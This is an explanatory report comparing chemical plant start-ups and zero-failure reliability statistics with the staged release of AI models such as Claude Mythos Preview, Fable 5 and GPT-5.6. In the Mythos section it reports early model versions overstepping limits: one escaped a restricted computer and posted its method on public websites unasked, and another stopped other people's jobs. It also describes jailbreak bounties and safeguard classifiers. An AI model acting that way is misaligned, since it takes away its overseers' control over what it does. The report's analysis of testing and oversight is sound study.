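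Merrow and colleagues advised companies to refit the equation to their own plants, but thought that even the original could separate high-risk projects from low-risk ones. RAND later published instructions for applying it, Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983).

RAND's 1981 report warns that some firms were already using the study's results to adjust their cost estimates before it was published, so anyone who applied the cost equation to those estimates would correct them twice. Suppose a company would once have estimated $100 million for a plant that costs $200 million. If it now estimates $200 million, an outside reviewer who doubles the figure will expect $400 million. The firms' reactions changed only the forecasts, because the chemicals in a plant behave the same whatever anyone predicts, but an AI system's users may change their behavior in response to a prediction.

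### Novelty mattered more than size

RAND found no detectable relationship between a plant's performance and its capacity or total cost. The total number of steps didn't matter either, once RAND accounted for the new ones. Large, complicated plants built from familiar parts tended to work.

Scale-up may still matter, because RAND's published correlations include the size of the plant but not how much bigger it is than the one before it. A modest plant may be hundreds of times bigger than its pilot, while a very large plant may be only slightly bigger than its predecessor. The count of new steps may include some of the effect of scale-up, since RAND regarded a large scale-up of familiar equipment as one form of unproven technology.

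In the equation, a step counts as new until somebody has used it commercially, even if it has worked in a pilot plant. Merrow and colleagues concluded that, to reduce the risk much, a demonstration plant should at least be big enough to use equipment as large as the commercial plant's. They also noticed that companies often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have introduced them separately. The plants that produced less than 40% of their design capacity had at least four new steps and very little data from earlier plants.

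An AI developer could similarly ask how many parts of a release, such as the model, its safeguards and its tools, have never been in general use, and how many it can assess using records from earlier public systems instead of relying on tests and theory. RAND's weights don't apply to software, but even a preview with many users may provide little information about a component added only at general release.

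### Why it is hard to tell whether piloting helps

RAND also asked the companies about their pilot plants and other development facilities, and found no relationship between these facilities and either cost overruns or performance. Merrow and colleagues say that missing data hampered this part of the analysis. Even complete data would not have settled the question, because companies don't choose at random which processes to pilot.

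Even a small pilot plant that combines the main steps is expensive, so project teams generally ask for one only when they can't get the design information another way. Some companies in the study were wary of large scale-ups and readily built pilots for new processes, while others were comfortable going straight from the bench to a commercial plant and built a pilot only as a last resort. At both kinds of company, the processes that get a pilot tend to be the difficult ones.

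This can make piloting look harmful when it is useful. Suppose that companies build 200 plants, half with easy processes and half with hard ones, and that piloting raises output by 5 percentage points for an easy process and 20 points for a hard one. The companies pilot 10 of the easy processes and 80 of the hard ones:

| | Easy processes | Hard processes | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 10 plants at 95% | 80 plants at 65% | 68% |
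| Not piloted | 90 plants at 90% | 20 plants at 45% | 82% |

The piloted plants perform worse on average, even though each performs better than it would have without a pilot. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that pilots are a waste of money.

Studies of completed plants can also overstate the value of pilots, because a company that pays for a thorough pilot may also hire better operators and design the plant more carefully. But these studies miss some of the most useful pilots. If a pilot shows that a process is hopeless, the company doesn't build the plant, and the money it saved isn't counted.

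A fairer comparison would match plants by their number of new steps and amount of earlier data. That would take many more than 43 plants, and engineers may know about difficulties not reflected in those measures. So RAND's failure to find a benefit is weak evidence that piloting doesn't work. The same problem would arise in AI if developers gave the longest previews to the models that worried them most. Those models might have more incidents after release than models with short previews, even if the long previews had prevented many more incidents.

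### McNulty's start-up curves

In 1998 the metallurgical engineer Terry McNulty compared how quickly 41 metallurgical and chemical plants had approached their design capacity, and sorted them into four typical curves, from Series 1, the most successful, to Series 4, the least. In a review of research on plant start-ups, Lager (2012) called the poor performance of many of these plants "scary".

McNulty also listed the traits that plants on each curve had in common. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), a blog post from an engineering firm that works with McNulty, summarises the lists. A plant can belong to a curve without having every trait in its row.

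| Curve | Pilot testing | Other typical traits |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | Detailed | Mature technology, experienced supervisors |
| Series 2 | Incomplete, or with unrepresentative samples | Prototype equipment, severe process conditions |
| Series 3 | Very limited, with important steps left out | Poorly understood feed, rushed design and construction |
| Series 4 | If any, ignores process parameters | Poorly understood chemistry, prototypes in at least two critical steps |

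McNulty and RAND agree that new equipment and poorly understood processes are risky. They seem to disagree about piloting because they were asking different questions. RAND looked at the type and size of a company's development facilities, while McNulty's lists address whether the tests covered the right steps with the right material. A company that ran a large pilot on unusually clean ore would have a substantial facility in RAND's data but an inadequate test by McNulty's standard.

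McNulty's evidence on piloting is open to hindsight bias, because a pilot is easy to call inadequate once the plant has failed, and similar gaps may go unnoticed at a plant that works. McNulty and Hatch also have some commercial interest in the conclusion, because Hatch sells help with start-ups and McNulty was once an executive at Hazen Research, which runs pilot plants. In a stronger test, engineers would grade the pilot work before anyone knew how the commercial plant would perform.

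Later work has mostly supported the general pattern. McNulty's *Minimization of Delays in Plant Startups* (2004) counted at least ten authors who had studied slow start-ups over the previous 30 years. According to Hatch's *The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026), the collection behind the curves has since grown to more than 150 projects, and the main causes of success and failure have stayed much the same. In *McNulty Curves*, MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty report no change in how they interpret the results. These updates come from McNulty and close collaborators, so they are not independent confirmation, and they do not test RAND's equation.

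McNulty and Hatch put more weight on people and outside events than RAND did. The successful plants McNulty studied had trained workers and technical support during start-up, and Hatch now adds that political stability and other factors beyond the owner's control can determine how a start-up goes. RAND deliberately excluded output lost to weak demand or a shortage of feed. It collected data on project management but found no relationship with cost overruns strong enough to use.

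Oddly, these problems persist even though companies lose so much money on them. RAND had already found no improvement between the older and newer plants in its study. Merrow and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most of a company's plants are fairly standard, so its usual forecasting methods seem to work. Many companies keep poor records of past projects. And after a failure, people find the immediate cause, fix it and feel sure that it won't happen again. They may be right about that valve or pump, but something similar goes wrong in the next plant.

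### KiOR: a demonstration that made oil

KiOR, a Texas company, used a catalyst to turn wood chips into crude oil, which it refined into petrol and diesel. KiOR's *Form S-1* (2011), filed before it sold shares to the public, reports that a pilot unit had run for more than 9,000 hours. A demonstration unit 400 times larger, designed for 10 dry tons of wood a day, had run for over 3,000 hours and made more than 32,000 gallons of oil. KiOR was building a plant in Columbus, Mississippi, designed for 500 dry tons a day, 50 times the capacity of the demonstration unit.

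KiOR's pilot and demonstration units were small by the Department of Energy's standards. KiOR's figures imply that the pilot handled about 50 pounds (23 kilograms) of wood a day, far below the one ton that the department requires of a biorefinery pilot. The demonstration unit was one-fiftieth the size of the Columbus plant, a ratio at the bottom of the department's range for demonstration units. The 3,000 hours of operation were cumulative, whereas the department asks for 1,000 continuous hours.

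KiOR told investors that its demonstration unit had yielded about 67 gallons of fuel per ton of wood. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a civil complaint that this figure depended on undisclosed assumptions (SEC, 2016). According to internal documents, typical yields would be 44 to 55 gallons if the assumptions were wrong. KiOR had run the tests with a commercially available catalyst because it couldn't get enough of the one it was developing for production. Some internal tests with its own catalyst gave lower yields.

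KiOR also assumed a catalyst replacement rate of 0.83%, although some internal documents gave a calculated rate of 7% for the demonstration unit. And it counted on recovering nearly all the oil lost to water and gas, using a method it never finished developing. According to the case record (SEC, 2016), the former chief executive, Fred Cannon, agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty in a settlement that was pending court approval.

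The Columbus plant did much worse than even the lower yields implied. KiOR shipped 75,000 gallons in the second quarter of 2013, after Cannon had forecast 300,000 to 500,000, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Trouble for KiOR's biowaste to biocrude business* (2013). After a year of operation, the plant could process 250 to 300 tons of wood a day and get about 30 gallons from each ton, Cannon said in Biodiesel Magazine's *KiOR outlines 2014 plan in operational update call*. That is 7,500 to 9,000 gallons a day, roughly a quarter of the 33,500 it would have produced at 500 tons a day and 67 gallons a ton, before counting any idle days.

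Part of the trouble was getting the wood into the reactor. In a filing quoted in Biofuels Digest's *KiOR update*, the company blamed design bottlenecks and unreliable equipment. RAND's results for solids plants would have given some warning of this. KiOR's filings don't show how many steps RAND would have counted as new. Assuming two new steps, no waste problems and no data from earlier commercial plants, RAND's equation predicts about 48% of design capacity. Columbus did worse, but even 48% would have been a bad forecast for the investors.

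KiOR's demonstration unit turned wood into oil, but it had not shown that the company could do so at the advertised yield with the catalyst it meant to use in production. The trial therefore did not meet the condition that the system released must be the same one that was tested. Running the unit longer with the substitute catalyst would not have fixed this.

KiOR had also planned to start building four plants, each three times the size of Columbus, in the second half of 2011, about a year before Columbus was due to begin production. Merrow and colleagues had warned 30 years earlier that companies lose much of the chance to learn from a first plant if they build the next ones before it is running well. Columbus made about 890,000 gallons of fuel in all, or about 25 days' output at the annual capacity of 13 million gallons given in KiOR's *Fueling the 21st Century* (2013). By March 2014 the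 plant was idle, and KiOR's *Form 10-Q* (2014) reported $196 million in write-downs and $1.7 million in product sales since the company's founding. KiOR filed for bankruptcy that November.

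## What a long run without failure can prove

KiOR's problems appeared within months of the Columbus plant's opening, but a rarer fault can stay hidden for years. The number of trials without a failure limits how common the failure can be, though that limit is often surprisingly high.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a process fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when

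(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value of *p* is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. It is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
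| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, since that also depends on how likely a low rate seemed before the run. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

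The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions stay the same during and after the run, and that someone notices every failure. If inspectors catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

### T2 Laboratories: 174 batches without an explosion

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch of the additive, the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including a co-owner, and injured 32 people, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

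The company's other owner, a chemist, had worked out the process from old patents and made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. T2 then built its production plant around a second-hand 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) reactor. The board's account includes no pilot plant between the two. If the vessels had the same shape, each litre in the large one had about a twentieth as much wall area to lose heat through. The glass reactor had never needed cooling and sometimes needed heating, but the first full-size batch got unexpectedly hot, and T2 had to add cooling to that step.

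After 174 batches without an explosion, the upper bound on the chance of one was still 1.7% per batch. At that rate, T2 could expect an explosion about every 59 batches, or every 20 weeks at the three batches a week it was making by the end. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, it would have needed about 30,000 batches without an explosion, which would have taken more than 190 years at that pace.

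Even 1.7% is too low, because the batches were not all alike. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten and increased the batch size by a third at Batch 42. Only 133 batches without an explosion were the final size, which gives a bound of 2.2%. Some batches that didn't explode would also count as failures under a stricter definition. Three of the first ten heated up more than expected, and in Batch 5 the reaction ran out of control. After Batch 11, one of the owners told investors that the plant had started up successfully.

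The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the only credible cause of the explosion was insufficient cooling. The intended reaction gives off heat, and operators normally started cooling at about 360°F (182°C). Above 390°F (199°C), a second, much more violent reaction begins between the sodium and the solvent. When the board had the recipe tested in small sealed cells, this reaction raised the temperature by 1,300°C a minute and burst the cells. The chemist's tests had never gone above 380°F, and the board thinks the owners probably didn't know about the second reaction.

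The chance of an explosion in any batch was the chance that the cooling would fail at a critical moment, multiplied by the chance that such a failure would cause an explosion. The 174 batches put a limit on the product but gave T2 almost no information about the second factor, which may have been close to 100%. If the cooling had failed badly once in every 200 batches on average, and the reactor had exploded every time it did, T2 would still have had a 42% chance of completing 174 batches without an explosion.

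There were reasons to expect the cooling to fail eventually. T2 replaced parts of the system only when they broke, a drain valve had already failed at least once, and operators had no backup water supply they could turn to quickly. A design consultant had said that a formal study of what could go wrong was needed, but the board found no evidence that T2 did one. A few small tests without cooling would have been far more useful than another hundred normal batches. Similarly, an AI preview in which the safeguards never go down provides no evidence about what the model will do without them.

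### Testing for one failure in a billion

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, but with much stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

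At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
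| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Chatbots are more promising because developers can run many copies at once. But someone or something has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. By the time Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers had become cheap enough for very large simulated tests. The main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the program judging the results could be trusted.

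Engineers have tried to avoid these long tests by adding redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if the teams tend to make the same mistakes, two versions might fail together once in 100,000 hours, which is over 300 times as often. A year-long test would probably not reveal the difference, because even at that higher rate it would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures.

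Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

Language models have the same weakness. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports on 34 models that answered a set of medical questions. Without reference material, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 97% did on the worst one. So if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a second model that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the developer can't assume that only one in a million gets through.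 The second model may be especially likely to miss the errors that the first one makes.

### What prior evidence can and cannot add

Engineers don't put an aircraft or an AI model into service solely because it completed a test run without failures. They also know how they built the system, what they checked and how similar systems have behaved. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results, by assigning probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test and then updating them with the results.

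Littlewood and Strigini first consider someone with no useful prior knowledge of a system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this person should estimate the chance of another *t* hours without one as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). They would therefore give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. A 1,000-hour test can justify giving the system an even chance of lasting a million hours only if one essentially believed that before the test.

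Good prior knowledge can shorten a test. In the United States, human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how this distance changes if engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, for instance because it has a simple emergency system that they have thoroughly verified.

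The engineers start out 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that the car has met this goal, and they want to be 95% confident (19 to 1) that it is at least as safe as a human driver. To be conservative, Zhao and colleagues assume that a car that missed the goal is only just worse than a human driver, because that kind of bad car is the hardest to detect. Such a car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, whereas a car that met the goal would almost certainly do so. Driving that far without a fatality is therefore enough to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If the engineers start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles, well above the 275 million from the simple rule.

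No amount of test driving can justify a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, because the engineers had no prior grounds for believing anything stronger. Small doubts about changes to the car also add a lot of test driving. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the company then updates it. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, they need no more driving. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. An AI developer that adjusts a model after its preview has a similar problem, even if it thinks the change is an improvement.

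The remaining doubt about a safety claim can matter more than the claim itself. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers are 90% confident that a system's chance of failure is 1 in 10 million, but allow a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the less likely case. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of safety assessments made before operation that proved badly wrong.

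A developer might also appeal to its record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if we know nothing about a method except that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good releases that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats the new product as just like the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two products are.

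### A million clean conversations

Suppose an AI developer gives a few thousand people access to a new model, and they have a million conversations with it without a single dangerous answer. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below 3 in a million conversations. If the model handles a billion conversations a week after general release, it could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers a week. This is the expected number of failures, calculated by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate, a first approximation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses.

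These figures are illustrative, but a billion conversations a week is realistic for the most popular chatbots. A service with a billion weekly users would reach that number if each user had one conversation a week. To show with the same confidence that there will be no more than one dangerous answer a week, the developer would need three billion conversations without a dangerous answer, which is three weeks of general use.

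Whether 3,000 failures a week are acceptable depends on what they are. If the "dangerous answer" is bad advice about removing a stain, the developer might reasonably go ahead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests a developer needs to run without a failure if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The developer needs 915 tests to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These numbers are about three times what the 3/*n* rule gives.

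A developer can also ask how far it may safely expand after a clean preview. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies this question for fleets of self-driving vehicles. If engineers are 92% sure beforehand that a system has no dangerous faults, then after a clean run they can be at least 95% confident that it will complete five times that much further operation without an accident. A fleet that grows at a steady rate reaches that amount sooner, so after a clean year the same confidence covers about another year and a half instead of five years.

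After a million clean conversations, the margin would be five million more. A model handling a billion conversations a week would use that up in about 50 minutes. The developer could instead expand in steps, stopping each time the total reached six times its previous level. The total would rise to 6 million, 36 million and 216 million conversations, then pass a billion on the fourth step. But few people who know today's chatbots would be 92% sure that one has no dangerous faults, and Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence in cars built for all public roads either. A developer who started with less confidence would have to take smaller steps.

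### How quickly an AI developer can collect evidence

Common failures are much easier to measure in a chatbot than in a chemical plant, because a chatbot has far more conversations than a plant has batches. T2 took almost four years to make 174 batches. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a week and its developer sends 1% of them to a new model, that model will have 10 million in its first week. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will then occur about 1,000 times, so the developer can measure its rate to within about 6% if it can recognise the failure.

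Running many copies also exposes very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. With a million copies running at once, such a fault would cause an error about every two days. A two-week trial of 1,000 copies would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it.

These samples are useful only if someone examines them. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 10 million conversations and find nothing wrong, *n* is 10,000 and the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a week at a billion conversations a week. An automatic checker can look at all 10 million, but if it misses nine out of ten failures, the bound is ten times higher than with a perfect checker. Rare misbehaviour is also harder to estimate from samples when the preview's users are unlike the public.

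The records also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied systems that decide whether a self-driving car should intervene to avoid danger. Such a system can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and a log that counts both as failures doesn't show how often the more dangerous kind happens. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A chatbot's content filter can similarly block a harmless question or let a harmful one through, so its developer needs to count the two separately.

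### Slow harms and shared causes

A fleet of 100 cars would need about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour to cover 275 million miles, as Strigini (2021) points out. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in less than seven weeks. The two tests provide equally good evidence about sudden accidents that are equally likely in every mile. But each car in the larger fleet would drive only about 27,500 miles, so the test would not reveal a part that wears out after 100,000.

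Some possible harms from AI are slow in the same way. A lonely person might come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or a programmer might accept a piece of code whose flaw nobody exploits until the following year. If a harm takes six months to appear, a two-week preview can't show it, even with ten million users. Similarly, more short tests at Savannah River would not have revealed a reaction that took more than two months to start. Developers can look for early signs, such as people spending more time with the chatbot each week, but this works only for harms they have thought of.

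The 3/*n* rule also does not hold when many failures have the same cause. All of a chatbot's users talk to copies of the same model. If the model's search tool starts returning corrupted results, or a news event prompts millions of people to ask a question it handles badly, the model may fail in thousands of conversations on the same day.

Two hypothetical models each handle a billion conversations a week and average 3,000 dangerous answers a week. The first gives about 3,000 every week. The second gives none most weeks, but gives 300,000 in one week out of 100. A preview with 1% of the traffic would include about 30 dangerous answers a week from the first model, so testers would catch the problem almost immediately. A four-week preview of the second would have only about a 4% chance of including a bad week. Sending it ten times as many conversations in those four weeks would not raise that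 chance.

For failures that depend on the week, four clean weeks are only four trials, however many conversations take place in them. The zero-failure bound on the share of bad weeks is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, so the preview can't rule out that half of all weeks will be bad. Similarly, if failures depend mainly on who the user is, a million conversations with 5,000 people count as about 5,000 trials. The bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they search for requests that make a model fail instead of sending it a random sample.

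## How AI developers stage the release of new models

AI companies open access to a new model in steps, which lets them control who uses it before general release, for how long and for what. How much evidence they have by then depends on all three.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs of English, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases, it worked with several universities to study how convincing the model's text was. By November it had seen no strong evidence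 of misuse.

This was close to scale-up in the engineers' sense, because each version was bigger and more capable than the last. Anyone could download each version. In most later staged releases, the model stays the same size and the number of people who can use it grows.

Researchers then began to describe the options more systematically. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a gradient from fully closed to fully open models, with hosted services and downloadable weights in between. Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which people use a model through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises both ideas and points out that a developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy of the weights. A developer that publishes weights therefore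 can't hold back a later stage of release from anyone who has them.

### The stages in use

Developers that keep their weights use some or all of the following stages.

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer measures | Who decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Reliability and reckless actions in real work | Company leaders |
| Outside testers | Hired experts, bug-bounty hunters, government institutes | Dangerous abilities, resistance to jailbreaks | Company leaders, sometimes after talks with government |
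| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | Usefulness for an agreed purpose, incidents | The company, sometimes with government |
| Limited preview | A capped group of customers | Errors, complaints, harmless requests blocked | The company, sometimes with government |
| Growing share of traffic | Some ordinary users, then more | Crashes, speed and complaints compared with the old model | Product and engineering teams |
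| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Abuse, new jailbreaks, incidents | The company, which can keep, change or withdraw the model |

Few models go through all six stages in this order. Outside testers often start while staff are already using the model, and the last two stages can merge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, could take 24 hours to reach everyone, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). In a day, developers can notice overloaded servers but can't learn much about rare or slow harms.

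AI developers also use stage names as loosely as the process industries do. OpenAI's "limited preview" of GPT-5.6 had about 20 participating organisations, far fewer than took part in the partner stage of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Early in 2026 Anthropic was training a model that looked much more capable than its predecessors. Staff could normally use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company first kept the model out of the tools that would let it act on company computers. The restriction lasted 24 hours, while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. Among other tests, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding tools and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found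 no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on 24 February.

The check missed the most worrying behaviour. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and message the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, but it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version, told to stop one evaluation job, also stopped everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it gave them to staff.

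Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which its automated tester had trouble imitating. A small test group could not try as many kinds of work as the whole staff, and a 24-hour deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The company changed the model's training in response to the incidents and thinks the final version is much better behaved. Some of the internal experience was therefore with versions that nobody outside the company would receive.

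The final model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Some had already been using it for several weeks.

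Commentators disagreed about whether the restricted release of Mythos Preview was caution or marketing. The DeepLearning.AI article says the caution may be justified, but compares the launch to OpenAI's early habit of promoting models by warning about them. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI held back GPT-2 without knowing what it might do, whereas a general release of Mythos Preview would have given any paying customer ways to break into most of the world's software. Willison, an independent developer without access to the model, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

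On 2 June Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need very robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

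One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic did not explain the change in either announcement. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or the company may have been applying a different standard.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, which went to Anthropic's existing partners, has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic expected the switch to Opus 4.8 to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that it would affect some harmless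 requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, calling the launch settings "deliberately more conservative".

Most of the evidence for the safeguards came from people trying to break them. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside testers had not found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

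A thousand hours of attempts by bounty hunters without a universal jailbreak does not rule out the public finding one quickly. If public attackers are no better than the bounty hunters and each hour is an independent trial, then by the 3/*n* rule the result is still compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 333 hours of effort. A thousand people attacking at once would put in that many hours in 20 minutes.

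The two months with partners did little to fill this gap. Glasswing partners had used an earlier model for defensive security work, while the public received a newer model with new safeguards and could ask it about anything. In April, Anthropic had planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Such a test resembles running a waste plant on simulant. It can reveal faults in the safeguards at low risk, but attackers have less reason to try hard to break safeguards on a weaker model.

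Anthropic also staged access to Fable 5 because it expected high demand, a reason unrelated to safety. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a gradual rollout is a trial.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's role

The US government already had some part in these decisions through the Commerce Department's voluntary programme for evaluating models before release. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had been giving the government early access, while Meta had not.

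In early June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that called for a more formal process. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

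Agencies had not finished the framework when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI showed the models and its plans to officials, who asked it to start with a small group. On 26 June it gave access to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026).

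The government's stated concern was cybersecurity. Officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned them that criminals could use a model like Mythos to attack important computer networks, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming everyone but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning. Earlier that month, the administration had issued the directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had gone through a voluntary government review and added safeguards in response, according to MacRumors (2026), so a developer could not treat a completed review as final permission.

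OpenAI complied with the arrangement but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wider release while it helped the administration work out a repeatable procedure. OpenAI did not object to staging itself, and gave its own reasons for a phased release: Sol was a large step up in ability, and tests can't cover every way people might use it or combine it with other tools.

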